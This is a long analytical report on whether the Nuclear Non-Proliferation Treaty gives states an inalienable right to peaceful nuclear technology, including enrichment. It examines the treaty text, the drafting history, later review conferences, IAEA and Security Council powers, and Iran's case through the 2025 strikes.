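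Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state who spoke for the United States in 2026, at first avoided mentioning a right to peaceful nuclear technology. His *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026), delivered on 29 April, refers instead to the technology's "tremendous benefits" and to help for "responsible NPT States". France, the United Kingdom and the United States also promised to expand access to "the benefits of peaceful uses" in a joint statement to another committee, transcribed by the United Nations (2026). A benefit for responsible states is close to what this report calls a conditional privilege.

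Within days Yeaw went further. Sokolski reports in *Can the NPT keep nuclear weapons from spreading?*, a commentary published on 6 May, that Yeaw told the conference there was no "inalienable right" to enrich uranium and called such rights "imaginary". In a reply recorded by the United Nations, Iran's delegate complained of "legally unfounded assertions" about "the imaginary right to enrichment".

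Sokolski took Yeaw's remark as a sign that the delegation had adopted the strict reading, but the reported words do not quite go that far. A government can deny that enrichment has special protection and still accept that the treaty permits it, much as a city can allow street parking without giving anyone a right to a space. Goodman could agree that the text contains no "inalienable right" to enrich. But Washington was also demanding that Iran give up enrichment entirely, and for that purpose denying the right served as well as claiming that the treaty prohibits enrichment.

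### Whether inspectors can give warning in time

The moderate and strict readings differ on a practical question about safeguards. Safeguards are supposed to alert other governments in time to act if a state takes material for a bomb, but they do not physically stop the state from taking it. Specialists call this alert timely warning.

If a country that has power reactors and buys its fuel abroad seized the fresh fuel, it would still have to build an enrichment plant, or reveal a hidden one, before it could make a weapon. Other governments would probably have months or years to respond. A country with a large enrichment plant and a stock of reactor fuel could expel the inspectors and feed the stock back through its centrifuges. Even if other governments found out on the first day, the IAEA's board would have to meet, governments would have to agree on a response, and the response would have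 to take effect before the uranium was ready. If the country already had highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, they would have almost no time to do this.

Measurement adds to the difficulty. A plant that processes nuclear material in bulk, as gas, powder or liquid, leaves some of it in pipes and filters, and no instrument measures the rest perfectly. Specialists call the difference between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". A reprocessing plant that handled 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 50 kilograms, and the IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb. Sokolski cites such gaps in Japan and the United Kingdom, which nobody suspected of theft, and wrote in 2010 that the agency could not account for many bombs' worth of material each year at declared fuel-making sites.

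The moderate reading has no complete answer to this argument. Goodman relies on the presumption that work under safeguards is peaceful, and on American officials' statements to other governments and the Senate in the 1960s that the treaty allowed enrichment under inspection. Those statements are good evidence of what the parties agreed to, but they do not show that the parties were right about what inspectors could do.

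Even so, the argument does not prove that every enrichment plant is outside the treaty's protection. The length of the warning depends on how many centrifuges a state has, how much uranium it stocks and how far it has enriched that uranium. A small plant that ships its product abroad every month gives far more warning than a large one holding tonnes of uranium. This suggests limits on plant size, stocks and enrichment levels. Parties could negotiate such limits, but the NPT sets none.

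Sokolski also complains that the IAEA has repeatedly failed to find secret plants. It is not obvious how banning declared plants would help inspectors find them, since a government willing to hide a plant would already be breaking the rules. But if no non-nuclear-weapon state could lawfully enrich uranium, inspectors who found a hall of centrifuges would not need to argue about its purpose, and the state could not train engineers or buy parts under cover of a civilian programme.

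### Whose plants would have to close

In the May 2026 commentary, Sokolski wants the treaty interpreted from now on to bar any state without nuclear weapons from making nuclear fuel. Taken literally, this would cover Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil as well as Iran. It would answer the complaint about discrimination among non-nuclear-weapon states, but it would also cause a quarrel with some of Washington's closest allies.

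The plan that President Bush announced in 2004 avoided that quarrel by letting countries keep the plants they had. Ford, presenting it to the 2005 conference, said that compliant states would face "no real or imagined discrimination", and pointed out that more than 170 parties had already decided that they did not need enrichment or reprocessing. But those parties had not given up the option of building a plant later. Under the plan, a compliant state that changed its mind would have been denied the technology, while an equally compliant neighbour that already had a plant could keep running it.

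China raised a harder case in May 2026. Under the AUKUS pact, the United States and the United Kingdom are helping Australia, a non-nuclear-weapon state, to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. According to the United Nations transcript, China's delegate said that each American submarine reactor holds more than 200 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. That would be enough for about eight simple bombs. The delegate also said that inspectors would be unable to check the material physically for decades. Earlier in the same meeting, Australia had responded to Russian criticism by saying that it does not seek nuclear weapons and that the submarines comply with the NPT.

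China has its own interests in making this criticism, and getting fuel out of a submarine's reactor would be much harder than drawing gas from an enrichment plant. Still, if the principle is that states without nuclear weapons should not hold material that inspectors cannot watch, it is difficult to explain why it applies to an Iranian enrichment plant and not to an Australian submarine. Treating Australia differently because it is more trusted is reasonable as policy, but the rule then depends on a judgement about governments rather than on the technology.

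### What compliant states have received

On the moderate reading, the treaty promises benefits in return for good behaviour, so it matters whether they arrived. Goodman cites the growth in the IAEA's technical assistance as evidence that they did. If spending had only kept pace with prices, population and membership since 1968, it would have reached about $104 million in 2024. It reached $156 million, so roughly $52 million a year is real growth. Spending also outpaced the world economy by about half.

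Goodman credits the NPT with part of this, because donors gave extra money to projects in member states to show that joining brought rewards. At the 2010 review conference, the United States and Japan helped launch a fund called the Peaceful Uses Initiative. Such aid has paid for cancer treatment and for releasing sterilised males to suppress disease-carrying insects. Most nuclear co-operation takes place through contracts between companies and agreements between governments. The number of countries with nuclear power rose from six in 1968 to more than thirty.

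These figures grew steadily from a very small start. The whole $156 million comes to about two cents a year per person worldwide. The IAEA was already giving assistance before the NPT existed, and nobody can say how much that assistance would have grown without the treaty. Oil prices and national ambition also contributed a good deal to the spread of nuclear power. Goodman has shown that membership brings some benefits, which is enough to refute the claim that the promise was empty.

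Developing countries mostly reply that they object to restrictions on equipment and technology, which more radiotherapy machines do not address. They read "fullest possible exchange" as covering the whole fuel cycle. At the May 2026 session recorded by the United Nations, Libya, speaking for the Arab Group, objected to suppliers' conditions that go beyond the treaty's obligations.

Goodman finds little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights, and New Zealand called the complaints "unfounded" at the same session. That is a fair challenge, because the developing countries' speeches rarely name a project that was stopped by a refused licence. But records of refusals leave out any ministry that didn't apply for an enrichment plant because it knew nobody would sell it one.

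The Arab Group had a more concrete grievance, and warned against further exemptions from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for states outside the NPT. In 2005 the United States began negotiating nuclear trade with India, which never joined the treaty and which, as Sokolski notes, had misused earlier American and Canadian civilian aid and tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. If access to technology is the reward for compliance, it is awkward to give it to a country that never accepted the obligations, and on this point Sokolski and the Arab Group agree.

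### Does it matter whether the treaty calls it a right?

Goodman calls these disputes "both bitter and pointless", arguing that expressions of rights "have no practical effect" and that review conferences would do better to discuss what help countries need and who will pay for it.

The claim holds up well for the supply of technology. No government appears to have obtained a reactor by citing Article IV to a reluctant seller, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran even though the treaty calls the right "inalienable". The assistance budget grew while diplomats were still arguing about what the right covered.

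It holds up less well for negotiations. According to Sokolski, the governments unwilling to give up their "right" in return for Bush's 2004 fuel offer included Australia and Canada. Neither was short of uranium or looking for a bomb. In May 2026 Iran's delegate told the conference that talks with the United States could not succeed while Washington denied the rights "enshrined in the treaty". Iran was using the treaty's wording to explain a refusal to its own side and to sympathetic states. The wording may not have been decisive, because Iran had been bombed twice during the talks and had other reasons to distrust them.

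Goodman also argues that text on rights can win consensus only if it quotes the treaty or refers to it without elaboration. But the parties have agreed on elaborations at earlier conferences. In 1985, 2000 and 2010 they agreed to respect each country's fuel-cycle choices, which goes beyond the words of Article IV. They also agreed on an elaboration that limits the right, when they added Article III to the list of conditions in the 2000 text.

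The claim may be truer now. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The 2026 NPT Review Conference*, reports that delegations used their right of reply, a short rebuttal after the main speeches, 34 times in the opening debate, compared with 5 times in 2022, on subjects that included enrichment rights. But the conference did not fail over Article IV. Under the disputed sentence, which Flatoff and Kimball quote, Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran also objected that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, likewise blamed a single regional issue and concluded that review conferences should not focus on such issues.

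## What the text, the drafting record and later practice support

Iran, Goodman and Sokolski each claim to read the same two paragraphs correctly. Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governments adopted in 1969, set out how to choose between rival readings of a treaty. The convention does not formally cover older treaties such as the NPT, and neither Iran nor the United States has ratified it. But the International Court of Justice treats the two articles as customary law, which applies even to states that have not joined the convention.

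Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context (including the preamble) and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take account of any later agreement among the parties about the treaty's meaning, and of any later practice that shows such agreement. Under Article 32, the interpreter may then use the drafting record to confirm a meaning, or to find one when the earlier steps leave the text ambiguous or produce an absurd result. So a text that all the parties accepted in 2000 normally outweighs a speech that one delegate made in 1967.

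### What the words limit

Article IV(1) protects a right to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy". Christopher Ford, in a chapter of a 2010 collection edited by Sokolski, observes that this phrase could cover only the energy itself or also the technologies used to produce it. The drafters used a precise term for enriched uranium and plutonium, "special fissionable material", in Article III but not in Article IV. The ordinary meaning of Article IV therefore does not guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel.

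A state needs no such guarantee, however, if nothing forbids it to make fuel. The United States gave its allies a set of questions and answers on the draft. The opening point, which Shaker quotes, is that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". The relevant prohibition is Article II's ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons. In ordinary speech, a company that enriches uranium to 5 per cent for a power station is not manufacturing a weapon. The strict reading has to extend the word "manufacture" to much earlier stages of production.

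The words "in conformity with Articles I and II" may limit the activities that the right covers, so that it protects a country's power stations but not its weapons workshop. Or they may set a condition on the state, so that breaking either article forfeits the whole right. Article I helps to decide between these readings, because it binds only the nuclear-weapon states. Ford asks whether China would lose its right even to peaceful nuclear work if it had helped Pakistan or Iran towards a bomb. That would be a strange result, since China's power stations would have played no part in the offence. It is more natural to read the phrase as a limit on activities. On that reading, the right does not protect a state's secret weapons programme, but these words alone do not take away the state's right to run a reactor that makes medical isotopes.

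The phrase omits Article III, on inspections, most likely because of timing. Shaker records that the wording of paragraph 1 never changed after the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967. In those drafts Article III was only a heading, because the two governments had not yet agreed on inspections. They filled it in only in January 1968. They could have added a reference to it when they reworked the rest of Article IV that month, but they left paragraph 1 unchanged.

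Article III is binding even though Article IV does not mention it, so the omission could affect only the consequences of a breach. A state that hid a civilian laboratory would still violate the treaty, but it might keep the protection of Article IV.

Ford, like Sokolski, interprets the treaty's purpose by starting from the preamble's principle of sharing "benefits". An American telegram to embassies described Article IV as a "specific elaboration" of that principle. Ford concludes that the parties promised to share benefits such as electricity, and left suppliers to judge each request for a technology as a matter of policy. This reading suits a treaty whose main object is to stop the spread of weapons. It fits less well with paragraph 2, which requires the parties to facilitate the exchange of "equipment" and "materials", because those words refer to physical goods. Ford concedes that Iran's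 reading of paragraph 1 is also "legally available", and claims only to have the better one.

### What the parties have agreed since

Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded that a decision adopted this way can count as a later agreement under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if it expresses real agreement on what the treaty means. Many diplomats regard the documents only as political commitments, so the best evidence is wording that the parties repeated over the years.

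When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they adopted principles that tied the right in Article IV to Articles I and II "as well as III", and they tied it to all three again in 2000. Robert Zarate notes in the Sokolski collection that the Non-Aligned Movement used the same formula at its 2006 summit. Iran was a member and was already in dispute with the IAEA. These texts add the link to Article III that the 1967 wording lacked. As Goodman holds, Article IV does not protect an activity that a state hides from inspectors.

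The promise to respect national fuel-cycle choices, which Iran cites from the 1985, 2000 and 2010 documents, goes back to a 1978 special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. In 1975, the first review conference had noted with satisfaction that nobody had identified anything in the treaty as affecting the inalienable right. But by 1978 suppliers had tightened their rules, and many developing countries complained. Shaker writes that delegates reached consensus by putting the relevant paragraphs in general terms. They agreed to respect each country's choices "without jeopardizing their respective fuel cycle policies or international co-operation agreements or contracts". The later conferences used close variants of this wording.

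This sentence partly supports each side. Suppliers write their conditions into agreements and contracts, so a contract that forbids the buyer to reprocess used fuel also deserves respect. Respecting a choice does not mean helping with it either.

The sentence is harder to reconcile with the strict reading. The governments that accepted it knew that several non-nuclear-weapon states were enriching uranium or planned to, and they promised to respect such policies without excluding enrichment. If the treaty had already prohibited those states' enrichment plants, the parties would have been promising to respect violations of it. Sokolski's argument is stronger when he asks governments to adopt a new interpretation. To count as a later agreement, that interpretation would need the consent of the parties generally, including Japan, Brazil and Iran.

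Practice supports the same reading. On 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT entered into force, West Germany and the Netherlands, neither of which had nuclear weapons, signed an agreement with the United Kingdom to develop centrifuges together. Britain was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. Non-nuclear-weapon states have run enrichment plants under inspection ever since.

Practice on exports settles much less. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required other countries to renegotiate their nuclear agreements with Washington and restricted exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology. Suppliers have maintained similar controls for decades, but developing countries have protested throughout, so the practice does not show that the parties agree.

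American officials have not agreed among themselves either. In 2004 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, said that the treaty gave no right to sensitive fuel-cycle technologies. Three years later the US Department of Energy said in a published document that every country in the treaty retained the right to pursue enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Leaders of a House of Representatives committee called this a mistake and asked the State Department to clarify. According to Ford, who worked there at the time, the department took four months to reply and did not answer the question.

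### What the negotiators turned down

The treaty text leaves the status of fuel-making open, so an interpreter may turn to the drafting record. Several governments tried to obtain a guarantee of supply. Mexico asked for a legally binding duty on the nuclear-weapon states to help develop other countries' peaceful technology. Italy pressed for a right to nuclear materials, and its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed that the nuclear-weapon states commit to handing over set amounts of fissile material. Spain wanted the clause on information to cover "the entire technology of reactors and fuels". Nigeria proposed that the nuclear-weapon states host visiting scientists to work with their own experts on nuclear explosives.

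The negotiators included some of the Mexican, Italian and Nigerian wording in paragraph 2, but none of the guarantees. Goodman adds that the United States made clear at the time that, in its understanding, the duty to "facilitate" would not override national laws, export controls or intellectual property, or compel anyone to supply material or technology.

Negotiators can drop an amendment because they disagree with it or because they think it unnecessary. When Italy asked for a right to nuclear materials, the United States first replied that the existing text already covered the supply of these materials. In June 1968, the UN General Assembly commended the treaty to governments in a resolution whose preamble, quoted by Shaker, goes further than Article IV. Under the preamble, signatories "will be able to acquire" source and special fissionable materials, as well as equipment for the processing,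 use and production of nuclear material.

This is the best evidence in the record for the developing countries' case on supply. It shows that the governments which voted for the treaty expected their industries to be able to buy such things. A supplier that refused every sale to every developing country would disappoint an expectation that the treaty's sponsors had encouraged. But resolutions of this kind do not bind states, 21 governments abstained and four voted against, and the wording does not oblige any particular country to sell.

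Governments do not seem to have believed that the treaty gave them a right to enrichment technology. Two months after it was signed, the states without nuclear weapons held a conference in Geneva. Ireland's delegate pointed out that Article IV gave no absolute guarantee that the benefits would reach everyone fairly. Spain complained that keeping enrichment methods secret went against the article's spirit. Switzerland proposed a resolution on effective access to advanced technology, including the secrets of enrichment. The conference settled for inviting the nuclear-weapon states to inform the IAEA regularly about what they might declassify. Countries that thought the treaty already entitled them to the technology would probably have demanded it outright.

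### The American assurances

The record is much clearer on whether a state may enrich uranium on its own. The negotiators knew that "manufacture" needed a boundary. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, compared making a bomb to climbing a long ladder and asked on which rung the treaty should stop a country. A ban on the last step would come too late, while a ban on early research would be intrusive and impossible to police. A 1965 Soviet draft would have stopped states earlier by forbidding them to "prepare for the manufacture" of weapons, but the final treaty does not contain those words.

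In November 1967 the Swiss government sent the American and Soviet co-chairmen a note saying it understood the ban not to cover uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium extraction or fuel manufacture for civil purposes. It asked the treaty's drafters to confirm this.

William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the American view of what counted as manufacture at the Senate's 1968 hearings on the treaty. He said that a full definition was not possible and gave examples instead. Enriching uranium, or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme, would not violate Article II "so long as these activities were safeguarded under Article III". Developing plutonium-fuelled reactors under safeguards would not violate it either. Building a prototype nuclear explosive would be a violation, as would producing components useful only in a nuclear explosive. Foster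 added that evidence of a weapons purpose would tend to show non-compliance, and that safeguards would ease suspicion but not settle the matter.

Goodman reports that the United States told other governments the same thing during the negotiations, and regards these statements as authoritative because Washington and Moscow drafted the treaty and decided on amendments together. The American answer to its own senators cannot bind other states, but it is more credible because the United States had good reason to want a broad ban and described a narrow one. The answer counts against the strict reading. It also counts against Iran's, because Foster's assurance covers enrichment that inspectors can see and that serves a peaceful programme, and a state could fail the test of purpose before diverting any material.

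The strict reading has some support in earlier debates. Burma's delegate said in 1966 that giving up the manufacture of weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissile material. But that was one country's view before the final text existed, and later American assurances explicitly addressed enrichment.

Ford goes back further, to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, an American study that called the production of fissile material intrinsically dangerous. It proposed that an international agency own all such plants and that nations lose the legal right to build them. Ford finds it hard to believe that the drafters of the NPT would have abandoned this long-standing caution. But governments had largely abandoned it in the 1950s. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and countries settled for national programmes under IAEA inspection, an arrangement the 1946 report had called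 unworkable.

Ford also explains persuasively why the negotiators were not alarmed. The main enrichment method then, gaseous diffusion, needed enormous and expensive plants. In 1964 a panel of American officials judged that none of the potential nuclear powers it examined was likely to build one. The negotiators may well have thought there was little need to ban something most countries could not afford. Cheaper centrifuges later proved that forecast wrong. This is a good reason to negotiate new rules, but it does not change what the parties accepted in 1968.

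### Whether an inalienable right can be lost

None of this explains the word "inalienable". The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard analysis in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978). The holder of an inalienable right cannot give it away, and the holder of a forfeitable right can lose it by wrongdoing. The two properties are independent, so a right can be both inalienable and forfeitable. People cannot sell their right to liberty, for example, but they can lose it by committing a crime. A copyright is neither, since a novelist can sell it but does not lose it by committing a crime.

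Some critics had argued that inalienable rights could not exist. MP-IDSA quotes their objections from a 1969 article by B. A. Richards. They reasoned that nobody can have an inalienable right to life or liberty, because it can be just to deprive someone of either, and a society may ask some people to risk their lives for the safety of the rest. Their argument works only if "inalienable" means that nobody may ever take the right away. Feinberg's definition avoids the objection because it concerns whether the holder can give the right away, and a thief imprisoned by a court has not given away his liberty.

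The negotiators seem to have distinguished an "inalienable" right from an absolute one. Ford records that they rejected a Romanian proposal to call the right "absolute". Mexico had suggested the article, borrowing the idea from the treaty that banned nuclear weapons in Latin America. Mexico's ambassador described that treaty's ban on weapons as unconditional and the right to peaceful use as conditional on not breaching the ban. The word "inalienable" therefore does not protect Iran from forfeiting the right.

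The word "inalienable" may still protect states in another way. Feinberg also distinguished between waiving a right and relinquishing it. A suspect who answers a police officer's questions today has waived the right to silence, but can still refuse to answer tomorrow. In 2005 several Western governments told the review conference that states may choose not to exercise all their rights. A country that accepts foreign fuel for twenty years and builds no enrichment plant is making that choice. A demand that it renounce enrichment permanently is harder to reconcile with an inalienable right, although states remain free to promise this in a new treaty.

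The Richards article also suggests that there is exactly one inalienable right, to the protection of a person's moral interests, person and property. If something similar held for states, their inalienable right would be to have their basic interests protected, not to have any particular machine. That would be consistent with a suspension that closed a country's enrichment plant but left its cancer clinics supplied. The comparison is loose because states, unlike people, acquire most of their rights by agreement and can change them the same way.

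### Who may suspend what, and by what vote

A state can forfeit a right only if someone has the authority to decide that it did wrong. The NPT does not create a court or a governing body for this purpose, so the authority comes from the IAEA's Statute and the UN Charter.

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments. If the board finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it and must inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not remedy the breach within a reasonable time, the board may suspend assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied. These powers apply only to help that the state has received, so they do not allow the board to close a plant that the state built for itself.

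The board decides such questions by a simple majority of those voting, not counting abstentions, so a finding can pass with the support of fewer than half of the 35 governments. Iran's complaint that a resolution passed narrowly has no legal effect, though it may be a fair political point.

Article XIX allows a heavier penalty, suspension from the rights and privileges of IAEA membership, for a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or a safeguards agreement. The board must recommend suspension, and the General Conference, where every member has a vote, must then approve it by two-thirds of those present and voting. A developing country accused of violations would thus have many more sympathetic governments in the General Conference than on the board.

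Iran wants proof of diversion before a state loses anything. The agency's model safeguards agreement for NPT members, which dates from the early 1970s, requires less. The board may act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so inspectors do not have to show that any uranium is missing. The board must consider how much assurance inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The model also excludes these findings from arbitration, so a state cannot challenge them before a tribunal. Iran's own safeguards agreement follows the model on both points.

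The Security Council has much wider powers. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it may impose sanctions or authorise force once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, without finding that anyone has broken a treaty. Such a decision needs votes in favour from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other agreement. So even if Article IV were unconditional, states would still have to obey a binding Council decision that restricted a country's nuclear work, as the Council's decisions on Iran from 2006 did.

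The Security Council could still act against a state that left the NPT. Under Article X, a party may withdraw by giving three months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. According to *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, an article written for an earlier review conference, the treaty and the UN Charter together allow the Council to act against a withdrawal that could threaten international peace.

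The Security Council's five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states, and they can veto any measure against themselves or their friends. This gives other governments a reason to distrust the Council's decisions regardless of how the sanctioned state has behaved, though it does not make those decisions unlawful.

### Where each claim stands

A non-nuclear-weapon state may enrich uranium under inspection for a peaceful purpose. The text does not forbid it, the American assurances allowed for it, and the parties have accepted it in practice for more than fifty years. Sokolski's strict reading is a proposal for a new rule, though a serious one given how little warning inspectors can provide.

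No state has a right to receive enrichment technology from any particular supplier. The negotiators had several chances to create such a right and did not. It is less clear how much refusal the duty to "facilitate" permits. A supplier may turn down one sale, but a supplier that turned down every sale would have difficulty showing that it was meeting this duty. The parties have never agreed on where between these two cases a breach begins.

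Inspection has been a condition of the right since at least 1995, so Iran cannot rely on the omission of Article III from the 1967 wording. Although the right is inalienable, a state can lose the protection of Article IV by breaking the rules.

How much protection a violating state loses, and for how long, is unsettled. The text suggests that only the offending activity loses protection, though the Security Council may impose whatever restrictions it thinks peace requires. Ford also asks how a state regains the right. If a government acquired centrifuges to build a bomb, it might regain the right to use them simply by promising to make reactor fuel, or it might have to give up the machines first. The treaty does not settle this, and neither have its parties.

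The Board of Governors has the authority to judge whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, but nobody has the same authority over compliance with Article II. A government may conclude that another state has been trying to build a weapon, and may publish its reasons, but its conclusion does not bind others. Governments can still refuse new sales on their own judgement, and the general law of treaties lets parties respond to a material breach. A government that cuts off existing supplies is in a stronger position after a finding by the board, because the accused state accepted the board's authority when it signed its safeguards agreement.

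## Iran as the test case

Iran has continued to claim its Article IV right to peaceful nuclear technology despite severe penalties. Since 2005, the IAEA's board has twice found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Security Council has imposed, lifted and restored sanctions, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran says it was exercising its right all along, while its critics say it used the right as cover for a weapons program.

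### Secret work and the first finding

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building an underground enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Heavy water is used in some reactors suited to making plutonium. Building Natanz in secret did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it.

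The breaches that inspectors found in 2003 were instead failures to report nuclear material and work to the IAEA. Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 and used some of it to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. It had also enriched uranium with lasers and separated a little plutonium. In November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, reported that Iran had hidden its centrifuge programme for 18 years, but that inspectors had so far found no evidence linking the undeclared work to nuclear weapons. Iran's critics have cited the concealment ever since, while Iran has cited the lack of evidence.

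Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile persuaded Iran to stop enriching while they negotiated. In an agreement made in Paris in November 2004, the three governments recognised Iran's rights under the NPT and described the suspension as voluntary and "not a legal obligation". This let Iran suspend enrichment without conceding that anyone had the right to make it do so. The arrangement lasted until August 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer that would have required it to give up enrichment for the long term. It then restarted a plant at Isfahan that converts uranium into the gas used in centrifuges.

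On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's board found in resolution GOV/2005/77 that Iran's "many failures and breaches", which ElBaradei had reported almost two years earlier, amounted to non-compliance. The board had held back while Iran kept its enrichment programme suspended, and acted within weeks of the restart at Isfahan. Iran concluded that the board was punishing it for a lawful activity and using old offences as the reason. The timing supports that suspicion, but the offences were real, Iran had admitted many of them, and the board did not lose its power to make the finding by delaying it to give diplomats time.

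The board had been gentler with South Korea. In 2004 the South Korean government disclosed that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. There were good reasons for leniency, since South Korea had enriched only a fraction of a gram, had come forward itself and had no enrichment plant. But both countries had worked with nuclear material that they were obliged to report, and the board never set out a rule explaining why it found only Iran in non-compliance.

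### The Security Council's demand

The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran responded by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, and it resumed enrichment. On 31 July the Council adopted Resolution 1696, which required Iran to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research. When Iran did not comply, the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 through Resolution 1737 and added three more rounds by June 2010.

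In the preambles to these resolutions, the Council recalled the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy, in conformity with Articles I and II. In Resolution 1737 it undertook to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment, so that negotiations could go ahead. Because the Council was asking Iran to pause one activity, its members could say that the right was intact.

The sanctions also exempted equipment for light-water reactors, the type that Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr, and the low-enriched fuel for them. They allowed IAEA assistance to continue for food, farming, medicine and safety. In effect, Iran lost protection only for the suspect activity, which is the kind of forfeiture that the treaty's text best supports.

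Iran rejected the demand. In December 2006 its ambassador to the United Nations, Javad Zarif, told the Council that the Council was punishing a nation for exercising its inalienable rights. Iran also argued that its programme did not threaten the peace, so the Council had no basis for acting under Chapter VII, and that no outside body could take away a right the treaty recognised. These were weak legal arguments, given the Council's powers under the Charter. Iran's objection was stronger as a complaint about the penalty, because its breaches concerned material and experiments it had hidden, while the Council ordered a halt at plants that inspectors were now visiting. The Council's members replied, in effect, that after 18 years of concealment nobody could be confident that the visible plants were the only ones.

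In 2004 Iran accepted as a voluntary step almost the same suspension that it refused in 2006, when the Security Council ordered it. The wording alone may not explain the difference, because by 2006 Iran had also elected a more confrontational president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and its engineers were closer to mastering centrifuges. One can say at most that the voluntary formula let Iran's leaders stop without appearing to surrender anything, and that the Council's order removed that possibility.

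The sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy but did not stop enrichment. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013. In September 2009 it acknowledged a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western intelligence agencies had already discovered. In February 2010 it began enriching to nearly 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor that makes medical isotopes.

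### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the others would lift their nuclear sanctions, and the Security Council would end its own. The limits gave other governments more warning of any Iranian attempt to build a nuclear weapon.

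The negotiators wrote that carrying out the deal would enable Iran "to fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", under the relevant articles of the NPT and in line with its obligations. After that, the other parties would treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. Iran could tell its public that six powers had recognised its right and that its centrifuges would keep turning. The American government could point out that the sentence did not mention enrichment and that full enjoyment came only after Iran had kept its promises. The parties also agreed that the limits would not set a precedent for other states or alter anyone's rights under the NPT, so the deal left the meaning of Article IV unchanged.

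The deal also led the IAEA's board to close an older inquiry in December 2015. In a report that month, the agency said Iran had run a co-ordinated set of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some of the work had continued afterwards, but the agency had no credible sign of any after 2009. The report is the best evidence that Iran once had a military programme alongside its peaceful one, but it also suggests that the military work had largely ended before the board's first finding.

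In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and reimposed heavy sanctions, while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying (*Iran refutes UN chief's claim that NPT caps enrichment*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). Trump thought the deal was too weak, partly because its limits would expire and partly because it did not cover Iran's missiles. Washington regarded the deal as a political commitment that a president could abandon, so it did not need to show that Iran had broken a promise.

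This episode supports Iran's case more strongly than any other. Iran accepted conditions, inspectors confirmed that it met them, and it still lost most of the benefits. Those benefits were sanctions relief, which is separate from the right in Article IV, and neither the IAEA's board nor the Security Council took part in the decision to withdraw them. But a government deciding whether to accept conditions on a technology would probably pay more attention to the outcome than to that distinction.

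Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps, beginning in July 2019. It called the steps reversible and said that the deal allowed them when other parties did not meet their commitments. After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran announced that it would no longer follow the deal's enrichment limits. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021, and to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

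The United States tried to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, mainly because Washington had left the agreement that allowed its parties to restore them. The Council was willing to refuse a penalty sought by a government that had itself broken the agreement, as courts often do in contract disputes.

### From 60 per cent to the strikes

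By the time of the June 2025 strikes, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, enough for ten or eleven simple weapons if Iran had enriched it further and lost little in the process. Iran had no civilian programme that needed anything like this amount. Its only operating power reactor, at Bushehr, uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

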